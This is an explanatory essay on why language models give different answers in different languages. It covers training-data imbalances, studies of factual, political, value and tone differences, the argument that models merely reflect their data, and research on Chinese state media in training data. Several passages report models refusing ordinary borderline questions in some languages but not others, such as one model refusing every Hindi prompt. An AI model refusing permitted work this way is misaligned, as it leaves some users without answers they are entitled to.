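# Language Model Answers That Differ Across Languages: Bias or Accurate Reflection of Training Data

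## How language models come to answer differently in different languages

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by training on large amounts of text, and the same model can answer a question differently depending on the language it is asked in. In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2025) tested this on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Her imagined user wants to go to a weekend protest against new labour laws and asks what to tell a sister who calls it dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped the user reassure the sister. In Chinese, it did this too, but it also reliably tried to talk the user out of going, and one reply suggested lawful petitions or a message to a representative instead.

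Some people call such a difference bias. Others make the reflection claim, which is that the model has only picked up what people write in each language, so the difference accurately reflects the training data (all the text from which the model learned) and is not bias. Some critics accept that the reflection is accurate but still object to it, because a faithful copy of what people have written can do harm. Much of this disagreement is about what "bias" should mean, but some of it is about factual questions of how the differences arise and how big they are. DeepSeek's replies are a poor guide to the size of the differences, because ChatGPT gave advice on protesting even in Chinese, and Piper took the reluctance to be peculiar to DeepSeek.

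### What a model learns from text

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large collection of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a conditional probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), which is how likely that piece is given everything before it. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the piece that actually follows gets a higher probability next time. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, using sample conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. Post-training produces a chatbot's helpfulness, its refusals and much of its tone.

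The language of a prompt affects the answer without anyone programming it to, because a model predicts what comes next given everything before it. In pretraining, Hindi text was usually followed by more Hindi text. A question in Hindi therefore makes the phrases, examples and opinions found in Hindi writing more likely, much as a question full of legal terms makes a lawyerly answer more likely.

How much text there is to draw on varies enormously. Developers seldom publish the exact mix of languages in their training data, so researchers use Common Crawl as a stand-in. Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and gives the copies away. It cites a 2024 count by the Mozilla Foundation, in which at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*,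 a test of how well models command 30 languages, set each language's share of the pages in a crawl from March 2026 beside its number of speakers, counting first and second language together. A selection:

| Language | Share of crawled pages (%) | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06 | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98 | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72 | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99 | 1,100 |
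| Spanish | 4.66 | 560 |
| French | 4.61 | 310 |
| Czech | 1.15 | 10 |
| Indonesian | 1.10 | 200 |
| Arabic | 0.65 | 370 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 85 |
| Icelandic | 0.038 | 0.37 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 80 |

Czech has nearly twice as many pages as Arabic, though Czech has 10 million speakers and Arabic has 370 million. Icelandic has almost four times as many pages as Tagalog, partly because the Philippine internet is largely in English. Hindi, which has about 610 million speakers, is not among the 30 languages, but *Chitrakshara* (2026), which presents a dataset for Indian languages, puts it at about 0.2% of Common Crawl.

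These figures are rough. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports almost the same shares for a July 2026 crawl (English 40.58%, Arabic 0.65%), but warns that they are based on counts of pages rather than words. Language-identification software also probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. The crawl is not a neutral sample of the web, since the crawler favours pages close to the web's well-linked core. Common Crawl says its data has "always been biased towards English content", and since late 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to send in web addresses.

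The imbalance can get worse at later stages. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) measures the languages of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training data. By volume, 57.4% of the data is in English alone, and another 29.8% is in collections that mix English with other languages. Arabic makes up only 0.2%, although it has 4.1% of the world's speakers.

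Models tend to translate less well when a language has little text. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into another language and back, and compared the results with the originals. Translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl (the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line), so each tenfold increase in text goes with a roughly similar gain in quality.

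If a model could draw only on text in the prompt language, though, a chatbot would be nearly useless in Tamil. Good ones aren't, because one set of parameters serves every language, and much of what a model learns from English text remains available when it writes Tamil. How much carries over depends on the model. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, scored from 0 to 1 how far the information in a model's answers matched its English answers to the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.65 in the languages that its documentation lists as part of its training and 0.61 in the rest. For Aya Expanse 8B, a small model that anyone can download, the averages were 0.56 and 0.09. (Some unlisted languages probably turn up in the training text all the same, so Gemini's figures may flatter the sharing.)

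Post-training also varies by language. Burkert and colleagues count ten of their 30 languages as receiving dedicated post-training and evaluation from every major AI company. Korean and Arabic are among the ten even though they make up little of the crawl, so a company can partly make up for a shortage of web text. In Persian, by contrast, Mortazavi and colleagues find plenty of raw text, including one collection of 72.9 billion tokens (the pieces into which a model cuts text), but little preference data (records of which answers people like better), which developers use in post-training.

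### Four kinds of difference

A difference between a model's answers in two languages may be an obvious fault for one kind of question and harmless for another, so it helps to classify the differences before measuring them.

- Facts: the question has an answer that holds whoever asks, and the reply in one language omits or garbles what the reply in another gets right.
- Contested political matters: governments or parties dispute the answer, as with blame for a war or the status of a territory.
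- Moral values: the replies approve or disapprove to different degrees, of abortion, say, or of spending more on a son's education than on a daughter's.
- Manner: the substance stays much the same while the tone, the candour or the caution changes. Refusals go here as well.

One reply can belong to several kinds at once. DeepSeek's advice to the protester differed in caution, and the subject was political.

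### How large the differences are

Gupta and colleagues compared the factual answers of 12 models in 30 languages. Each model answered 150 questions in each language, from fields such as chemistry and African history. The researchers translated the non-English answers into English and used another language model to split all the answers into single claims. P is the share of claims in the translated answers that the English answers support, and R is the share of claims in the English answers that the translated answers support. The score is 2PR/(P + R). A short, vague answer can have a high P if the English answer supports its few claims, but its R will be low, which lowers the score.

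GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models, averaged 0.68, with 0.74 for Romance languages such as Spanish and 0.60 for Dravidian languages such as Tamil. Aya Expanse 8B dropped from 0.61 to 0.06 between the same two families. Two answers from Meta's Llama 3 8B about Mendel's laws of inheritance illustrate low scores. Asked in English, the model wrote 365 words and explained three laws. Its Hindi answer, 85 words in translation, presented two laws, numbered them second and third, and misdescribed them.

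These scores somewhat overstate the effect of language, because two English answers to the same question would not match perfectly either. Translation accounts for little of the gap, since English answers translated into another language and back still scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Using the English answer as the standard is a more serious limitation, because a model that was wrong in English and right in Spanish would lose points. The models are also old, and Burkert and colleagues find that the penalty for languages with little text is shrinking from one release to the next, at least in translation.

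The differences look smaller on contested political matters. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models' attitudes to countries using 109 historical events, from the First Opium War to recent trade sanctions. Each event had a neutral description and two statements, each from the viewpoint of a different country involved. Four models had to choose one viewpoint, call both equally correct, or call both misleading. Some models strongly favored particular countries, especially GPT-4o-mini, which usually sided with the United States. The paper reported only marginal differences when the prompts were translated into Russian, French and Chinese.

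Their own figures could support a slightly stronger claim than that. On the 14 events that set the United States against China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 78.6% of the time in English (11 events) and 57.1% in Chinese (8 events). But Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, chose the American view more often in Chinese (50%) than in English (28.6%). With so few events, a shift of three could easily be chance, and the two models shifted in opposite directions. An explicit instruction had a far larger effect. When an English prompt told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese view on 13 of the 14 events.

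The results on moral values seem to conflict. Piper based 15 questions on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. She kept some survey questions unchanged and rewrote others as requests for advice. She paid human translators to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each question three times in each language, including English.

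The answers to most questions hardly differed between languages, which Piper welcomes. In all six languages, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education should come before a daughter's. In any of the languages, they would have told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault and where she could find help. When a parent wrote that he "didn't believe in" his son's being gay, ChatGPT gave much the same advice in Arabic as in English, which was to listen and not to judge. However, the models sometimes declined to answer borderline questions in English and French that they generally answered in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese.

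*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (March 2026) found that newer models still express different values depending on the language of the prompt. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model scored a set of sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per topic in each of four languages. Under Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech stayed comparatively stable. The standard deviation of a topic's scores across languages was typically 6.9 points for Opus 4.6, 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for each of the smaller models, though the difference between large and small models could be chance (p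 = 0.12).

The shifts are modest on a 100-point scale, and some don't fit an obvious pattern. Chinese prompts produced relatively high scores for homosexuality from both of the larger models. Sonnet 4.6 scored almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. A quirk of post-training seems a more likely cause of the refusals than the Hindi training data, since it is hard to see what in Hindi writing would teach a model to refuse a request it answered in Arabic and Chinese.

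There is more data on differences in manner than on the other kinds. Gupta and colleagues included a small test of empathy. They gave the models 100 messages from people in distress and checked whether the replies in each language showed the same forms of empathy as the English ones, such as expressing warmth or asking about the person's feelings. GPT-4o's replies matched its English ones in this way 82% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B's did 45% of the time, but nobody checked whether translation had preserved the empathy.

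Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which the company published in July 2026 about its own model, used 309,815 real conversations. In all of them a user had given Claude a subjective task, one with no single right answer. The sample drew equally on three versions of Claude and on the 20 most common languages on the company's chat site, which comes to about 5,000 conversations for each pairing. Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence or absence of 339 values, and a statistical procedure then compressed the labels into axes according to which values tend to appear together. Four axes came out:

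- Deference against caution, or going along with what someone wants against guarding them from risk. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.
- Warmth against rigour. Hindi and Arabic had the warmest replies, with more humour and more praise for the user's ideas. English and Russian had the most rigorous, with more corrections and more requests for evidence.
- Depth against brevity. English leaned towards depth and Arabic towards brevity.
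- Candour against execution, or foregrounding doubts and errors against handing over a polished result. Dutch leaned towards candour and Indonesian towards execution.

The languages differed most on warmth versus rigour and on candour versus execution. People who write in Hindi may want different things from people who write in Russian, so Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. These controls rule out the simplest alternative explanation but not every one, because they account only for what the labels record, and the model that assigned the labels may judge warmth differently in Hindi and in Russian.

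The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, and language explains only part of that 15%. The average position of Claude Opus 4.7 lay 0.24 standard deviations towards caution from the mean of all conversations, and Anthropic describes such gaps between models as small beside the variation from one conversation to the next. A user would struggle to notice a gap of that size in a single chat, but it could still add up over millions of chats. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

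Anthropic does not know which properties of its training data produce the differences. It suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with a lot of text, and that professional writing may make up a larger share of the text in some languages than in others. It is also unsure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language, or it may be serving some language communities worse than others.

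### Why the tests disagree

The findings conflict partly because the tests differ in what they can detect. A scale from 0 to 100 can show that a model approves of something slightly less in Arabic, but an agree-or-disagree question has only a few possible answers and can miss the shift. Suppose a model scored homosexuality at 80 under an English prompt and 65 under an Arabic one (the numbers are invented). It might well still advise the worried parent to listen to his son in both languages, and Piper would find no difference. She noticed that open-ended questions produced more variation than agree-or-disagree ones. The choice of topics also matters, since several of her questions touched on gender equality, which was among the stable topics in the March test. Salnikov and colleagues included both national viewpoints in the prompt, so the prompt language probably had less effect than it would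 on a question that a model must answer from what it has learned.

Another possible explanation is that models reason in English even when the question is in another language. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Piper sent most of her questions through the companies' programming interfaces, but when she tried a few in an ordinary chat window, she saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason in English and then translate its conclusion. If other models do the same, their verdicts should be uniform across languages, while their manner could vary more because they still have to word the answer in the user's language.

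This explanation is tentative, and Piper treats it that way. She observed it in one model and could only guess about the others, because OpenAI does not publish its models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from the same company as the one she observed, still shifted its scores under Arabic prompts. Running one model on the same questions with its reasoning in English, in Arabic and switched off would do much to settle the question.

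Answers can also differ between languages by chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run even within one language. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). That is 0.82s for the three runs in Piper's test, 0.32s for the 20 runs in the March test, and about 0.01s for Anthropic's roughly 15,000 conversations per language. Anthropic's conversations were not repeats of one question, so s is not the same quantity in all three cases, but the orders of magnitude hold. Anthropic could therefore detect shifts that were much too small for Piper to detect on any single question.

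Small samples can also make differences appear where there are none. Piper asked ChatGPT which qualities children should learn at home, and it listed good manners, independence and hard work in Chinese, but tolerance, independence and perseverance in English. DeepSeek, asked in Chinese, consistently put tolerance and respect for other people first, which counts against the explanation that ChatGPT had absorbed a greater emphasis on manners and diligence from Chinese texts. Piper concluded that people should be slow to explain such differences by culture, because the cause is often chance.

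## The argument that a model only reflects its data

Written out in full, the reflection claim is the conclusion of an argument with five steps:

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of the text it learns from.
2. Text differs between languages.
3. So a model that has learned faithfully will give different answers in different languages.
4. A faithful copy is not at fault for what it copies.
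5. So the differences are not the model's bias.

"Distribution" here means how often each piece of text follows a given passage. Steps 1 to 3 explain how the differences arise, and a critic can accept all three without accepting the conclusion. The moral part of the argument depends on step 4, which is a claim about copies in general that research on language models could not establish.

### Why a perfect learner copies its text

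Step 1 has a mathematical basis. During pretraining, the training procedure scores the model by its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. Let p(x) be how often the continuation x follows a given passage in the training text, and q(x) the probability that the model assigns to it. The loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. It splits into two parts:

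L(q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)].

The first part depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The second part, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) describes this as a well-known property of the loss. The textbook *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) adds that minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the parameters that make the training text most probable.

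Suppose that countries A and B both claim an island (all the numbers here are invented). Among the texts in language A that assign the island to one of the two, 70% assign it to country A. In language B, only 10% do. Let q be the probability that the model completes "The island belongs to" with country A. The loss in language A is then −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. The same calculation for language B gives 0.1, so a perfect learner reproduces both figures. A model that tried to be consistent would do worse, as these losses show (with natural logarithms):

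| How often the model answers "country A" | Loss in language A | Loss in language B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% in language A, 10% in language B | 0.611 | 0.325 |
| 40% in both | 0.795 | 0.551 |
| 50% in both | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Both consistent models have a higher loss in both languages, so pretraining pushes a model away from consistency whenever the texts conflict. The calculation would be the same even if a court had settled who owned the island, because ownership is not part of it.

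No real model reaches this optimum. *A Mathematical Exploration* attributes this to imperfect optimisation, finite data and limits on what a model can express. Getting close may not be enough either. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) points out that, in the worst case, even a small gap in the loss guarantees little about the text the model generates.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) considered facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. A language with little text probably has a larger share of facts that appear only once, so the model will make up more answers in that language unless it can fill the gaps from other languages.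 The data causes this difference, but the model hasn't copied the made-up birthdays from any text, so Step 4, which excuses copying, doesn't excuse these errors.

The argument also leaves out post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint a test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers, the model was well calibrated, meaning answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. It was less well calibrated afterwards. Post-training has goals other than matching the frequencies in a collection of text, so at best the mathematics describes the model a developer starts with when building a chatbot.

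### Who makes the argument, and what they use it for

People use the argument to explain where a difference between languages came from, to deny responsibility for it, or to defend the output as informative. These uses are easy to confuse, but tracing a difference to the training data does not settle who is responsible for it or whether the output is informative.

The best-known dispute over this explanation concerned a program called PULSE, which generates sharp portraits from blurred ones. In June 2020 someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got back a portrait of a white man. According to VentureBeat, the program also gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), responded on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and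 that the same program would make everyone look African if it learned from a Senegalese dataset. This is the reasoning of steps 1 to 3, with countries in place of languages. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the posts that followed.

Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, replied that people can't just reduce the harms to dataset bias. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause. He listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features a system uses, the model's architecture, the training objective, and how people deploy the system. But he maintained that data was the primary cause in modern systems, which learn their own features. As a remedy, he recommended equalising how often each category appears in training. A few days later, as Synced (2020) reported, he told Gebru that he cared deeply about keeping AI from amplifying biases. So he did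 not offer his explanation as an excuse. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, still thought that it worked as an excuse because it moved responsibility away from the designer.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued in that exchange that even photographs of the whole American population would not determine what PULSE produced. With a loss based on average error, he wrote, almost everyone would look white, but with one based on median error, more people might look Black. His point also applies to text. Asked about the island, a model that draws its answers at random from its learned probabilities names country A 70% of the time in language A and 10% of the time in language B. If the developer sets the same model to always give its most probable answer, those figures become 100% and 0%. This setting widens the gap from 60 points to 100, although the data is the same.

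Meta gave a similar explanation for the politics of chatbots in *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025), its announcement of a new family of models. It wrote that all leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributed this to the kinds of training data available on the internet. But Meta drew the opposite conclusion to step 5, calling the lean a bias and making its removal a goal. It reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and refused under 2% of prompts on debated topics, down from 7%.

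These results are hard to reconcile with Meta's own explanation. The politics of the internet can hardly have changed that much between two releases, so if the lean really halved, much of it must have been within the company's control all along. Meta's description of the lean was also disputed. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reported that experts saw the move more as an appeal to the political right than as an attempt at neutrality, and noted that Llama already gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers.

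The argument that biased output can be informative predates chatbots. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied a word embedding built from 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. For 50 occupations, they measured how much closer the occupation's name was to female words such as "woman" and "her" than to male ones, and compared the result with the percentage of women in that occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. For names used by both men and women, the correlation with census figures was 0.84.

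Those correlations are high, but they show only that the associations rise and fall together with the statistics. If the embedding had doubled the strength of every association, the correlation would still have been 0.90. The embedding may have exaggerated the associations, since Caliskan and colleagues say that embedding algorithms substantially amplify the signal in raw counts of which words occur together. The same embedding also associated European-American names with pleasant words more strongly than it did African-American names, a prejudice it picked up in the same way as it picked up who works as a nurse.

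They use "bias" for any such regularity and "prejudice" for the unacceptable ones, hence their remark that "eliminating bias is eliminating information; eliminating prejudice takes more thought". In their example, someone who wants to infer from old job advertisements whether more men or more women worked in a trade needs the same associations that would be harmful in software for judging applicants. They would rather correct how a system acts than remove what it has learned, although they also suggest choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible. They add that explaining where prejudice comes from does not justify prejudiced behaviour.

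Historians have used the same property. Stanford News (2018) reported that a team at Stanford used word embeddings to trace how gender and ethnic stereotypes in the United States had changed since 1900, which the team could not have done if it had first corrected the embeddings for bias.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) extended the defence to language models in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, a response to a widely read paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues on the dangers of large language models. He took them to want models that reflect the world as it should be, and thought it at least as legitimate for a model to reflect language as people use it. He argued that a model that had never seen a slur could not detect one in an abusive message, and that a scholar comparing political speeches needs the hostile undertones left in. He granted that such language is inappropriate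 on many occasions, maybe most, but doubted that the language model was the right place to deal with it. He preferred to handle it case by case in the application built on top.

LeCun, Meta, Caliskan and colleagues, and Goldberg therefore do not make the full argument, since none of them concludes that developers are not responsible for what their systems produce. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay on AI ethics, even treats the comparison of AI to a mirror as a reason to make AI fairer, and includes the worldviews of AI's creators in what the mirror shows. The denial of responsibility is mostly a conclusion that critics fear people will draw from the explanation. It still deserves an answer, because "it only reflects the data" is a natural reply to a complaint.

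### What an accurate output is accurate about

An output can only be accurate with respect to a target, which is the thing it is supposed to match. Several stages separate the world from a chatbot's answer. Speakers of a language form views about the world, some of them publish text, a developer selects some of that text as training data, and the model produces output from it. "Accurate" means something different at each link of this chain. The island can illustrate this with a few more invented figures for language A:

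| Link | Result: share in favour of country A | What "accurate" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| From the world to speakers' views | 50% of speakers | People's beliefs are true |
| From speakers' views to published text | 60% of texts | Views appear in print in proportion to the people who hold them |
| From published text to training data | 70% of selected texts | The selection keeps the proportions of everything in print |
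| From training data to output | 70% of answers | The model keeps the proportions of the selection |

The figures could rise for ordinary reasons. People who feel strongly about the island write about it more than others do, and a developer who filters for well-edited prose may end up with more text from the national press. The model here reproduces its training data exactly, but someone who treated its answers as a poll of speakers would still be off by 20 points. None of the percentages in the table establishes who owns the island.

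The cross-entropy argument applies only to the last link. People who say that a model "just reflects reality" assume that the other three links are equally precise, but no training procedure enforces them. A model's answers can therefore differ greatly from reality. When the chatbots Piper tested were willing to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve the same treatment as anyone else, they typically agreed strongly, whereas only 12% of people in the World Values Survey did.

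Caliskan and colleagues compared their embedding directly with labour statistics. Their result shows that a model's associations can match a fact about the world very well, but it does not show that each step between the world and the model is accurate. The result is also limited to English text and American jobs. People know from daily life roughly how many nurses are women, and they write accordingly, but most people who write about a disputed island have never been there and have no such experience to draw on.

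A commenter on Goldberg's essay broadly agreed that a model of language use should reflect how people use language, but he questioned whether a model trained on web text is such a model. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on articles shared on Reddit. Those articles are a fair sample for studying the worldview of Reddit users but a poor one for training a general-purpose model, because Reddit users do not represent the general population.

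### A photocopier, an archive and an adviser

Step 4 sounds obvious because the first examples of copying that come to mind are like a photocopier reproducing a libellous leaflet. The photocopier has done nothing wrong. The blame lies with whoever wrote the leaflet, and perhaps with whoever made and handed out a thousand copies. The example supports step 4 for the machine, but it does little to excuse the developer, who corresponds to the person who made and handed out the copies.

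A newspaper archive is a better analogy for the reflection claim, because people run archives deliberately and can still be blameless for what is in them. An archivist who finds a racist editorial from 1920 should keep it and leave the wording unchanged. Readers come to the archive to learn what newspapers printed, and they can see the paper's name and the date, so they don't mistake the editorial for the archivist's opinion.

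Suppose a man asks an adviser which country owns a disputed island. The adviser knows that 70% of articles in the local press give it to country A, so he draws from ten cards, seven marked "country A" and three marked "country B", and reads out the result as his answer. Over thousands of clients, the proportions of his answers match those in the newspapers almost perfectly. But each client hears one flat statement, with no mention of the newspapers or the other cards. If a client complained, the adviser could truthfully say, "I only repeat what people write here", but this would not excuse his answer, because the client had asked about the island, not the press.

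A chatbot is usually in the adviser's position, because people ask it about the world and it answers in its own voice without naming a source for each sentence. But if they ask how newspapers in language A describe the island, they are using it as an archive, and the right answer is a faithful report of the slanted coverage. So step 4 holds for some requests and fails for others, even with the same model and training data.

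The defence of output as informative has the same limit, because only the whole distribution of answers is faithful to the data, and an ordinary user never sees it. A researcher who asks the model the island question a thousand times in each language recovers the 70% and 10% figures and learns something about the texts. But a user who asks once gets "country A" or "country B" and learns neither figure.

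The problem is easy to see in translation, because the user supplies the source text. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". Caliskan and colleagues found that Google Translate turned two Turkish sentences with this pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Across 50 occupations, the strength of a word's gender association in the embedding predicted the choice of pronoun almost perfectly. The translations matched the statistics of English text, which is not what a user wants from a translation, and they added information about gender that the Turkish sentences did not contain.

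Researchers already reject the step from 4 to 5 when they score factual answers. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of false answers, because large collections of text contain many falsehoods and a pretrained model may repeat them. They still count these answers as errors. Anyone who wants to excuse copied opinions but not copied falsehoods would have to explain what makes opinions different. For a disputed island, one possible explanation is that there may be no agreed answer for the model to get wrong. But that defence relies on the lack of an agreed answer, and it would apply whether or not the model copied its answer from the data.

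### Choosing the text

A developer decides which training data to collect and which to discard, then offers the resulting model to the public as a product. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records that Meta trained Llama 4 on a mix of publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products and services. Meta also says that it filtered the pretraining data, used ten times as many multilingual tokens as for Llama 3, and discarded more than half of one set of post-training examples because they were too easy. Each of these decisions could change the model's answers in some language. On this view, the developer is responsible for offering a product that reproduces its sources, even if it reproduces them perfectly.

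Defenders of the reflection claim can reply that no collection of text is neutral, so the developer had no unbiased option to choose. Some would add that people could not agree on what unbiased text looked like. LeCun said on a podcast in 2024 that an unbiased AI system is impossible because people differ over what counts as bias, as Ananya Gairola of Benzinga reported. Piper similarly argues that removing some biases from models that learn from the modern internet would introduce different ones.

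An anonymous reviewer of Rogers's paper argued that training sets have become so large that they are no longer samples but "the entire data universe", which would mean that developers are not choosing anything. Rogers answers that this would be true only if the collection contained everything that people say and write. No collection does, and the omissions are not random, because people have unequal access to technology and unequal power to protect their privacy and copyright, and because a great deal of conversation takes place on closed platforms such as Facebook. She concludes that even taking whatever text is easiest to get is "an act of curation".

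The more modest reply, that every collection has some slant, is surely right, but it supports the reflection claim less than it seems to. It answers the complaint that a developer's data is not neutral, since no developer could meet that demand, but it does not excuse a developer that could have chosen a better collection at a reasonable cost, or that knew about a slant and did not disclose it. It also weakens the idea of passive reflection, because each language has many possible collections of text rather than one natural one, and someone has to choose which of them the model will reflect.

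Rogers takes seriously the worry that deliberate selection could impose one group's values on everyone. She notes that discrimination by skin tone exists in both the United States and India, but skin tone is a proxy for race in the United States and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A list of prejudices drawn up in one country would therefore miss much of what matters in the other, which is a particular problem for a model that serves both. She argues that developers may use either a convenient sample or a carefully designed one, as long as they document for users whose language it represents and what it is for.

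Meta's explanation of its models' politics fails that test. Gizmodo pointed out that the company blamed the data available on the internet without disclosing the data it used for Llama 4. Outsiders could measure how the model answered, but they could not compare its answers with the text it supposedly reflected.

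## Whether outputs match the data and the data match the speakers

For Chinese political writing, researchers have come close to comparing models' answers with their training data. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced one kind of text from Chinese newspapers into training data and then into chatbots' answers.

The text is state-coordinated media, news that a government has scripted or curated. If such text changes a model's answers, then outputs do follow the data, consistent with the reflection claim. But this kind of news is weak evidence of what its readers think, so the same result would also be a reason not to treat the answers as representing the speakers' views.

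### State-coordinated media in training data

Waight and colleagues searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl, for two collections of articles. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

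To detect copying, they listed every run of five consecutive words in each document and measured how similar two documents' lists were. If no run occurs twice within a document, the similarity is k/√(mn), where m and n are the numbers of runs in the two documents and k is the number they share. A web page with 900 runs and an article with 400 would need to share 120 runs to reach 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One thought that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other thought that 95% did.

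About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the search term. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Most matched pages share only some passages with a state article, often because the page combines several items.

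The researchers also report that these matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is slightly uneven, because it counts copies of the matched text anywhere on the web but only counts Wikipedia's text on its own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was still 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who discarded all those sites would keep most of the copies. Removing duplicates does not solve the problem either, because these copies remained in CulturaX after deduplication.

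CulturaX is not the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers keep that data secret. To find out whether commercial models were trained on the same material, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and a similar number that were typical of the other text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and counted it as memorised if the model's continuation was close enough to the real ending. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict, so greater predictability does not explain this result. The test is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't measure how much of it they were trained on, because the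 researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to memorise.

### Adding more of it to a model

Text can be present in training data without making any difference to the answers. Waight and colleagues therefore took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They made three versions:

- One learned from scripted news.
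- Another learned from unscripted articles in state-controlled media, with similar topics and dates.
- The last learned from ordinary Chinese web pages in CulturaX, excluding state-coordinated media.

Every version then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

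After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages both answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the version trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

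This is the most direct evidence in the paper that outputs follow the data, because the researchers changed only the data. The comparison between the three versions matters most because if any Chinese text had the same effect, the result would show only that people write more warmly about China in Chinese than in English. That probably explains some of the effect, since ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable. But those pages come from a censored internet, so they are not a reliable measure of what people would write without interference.

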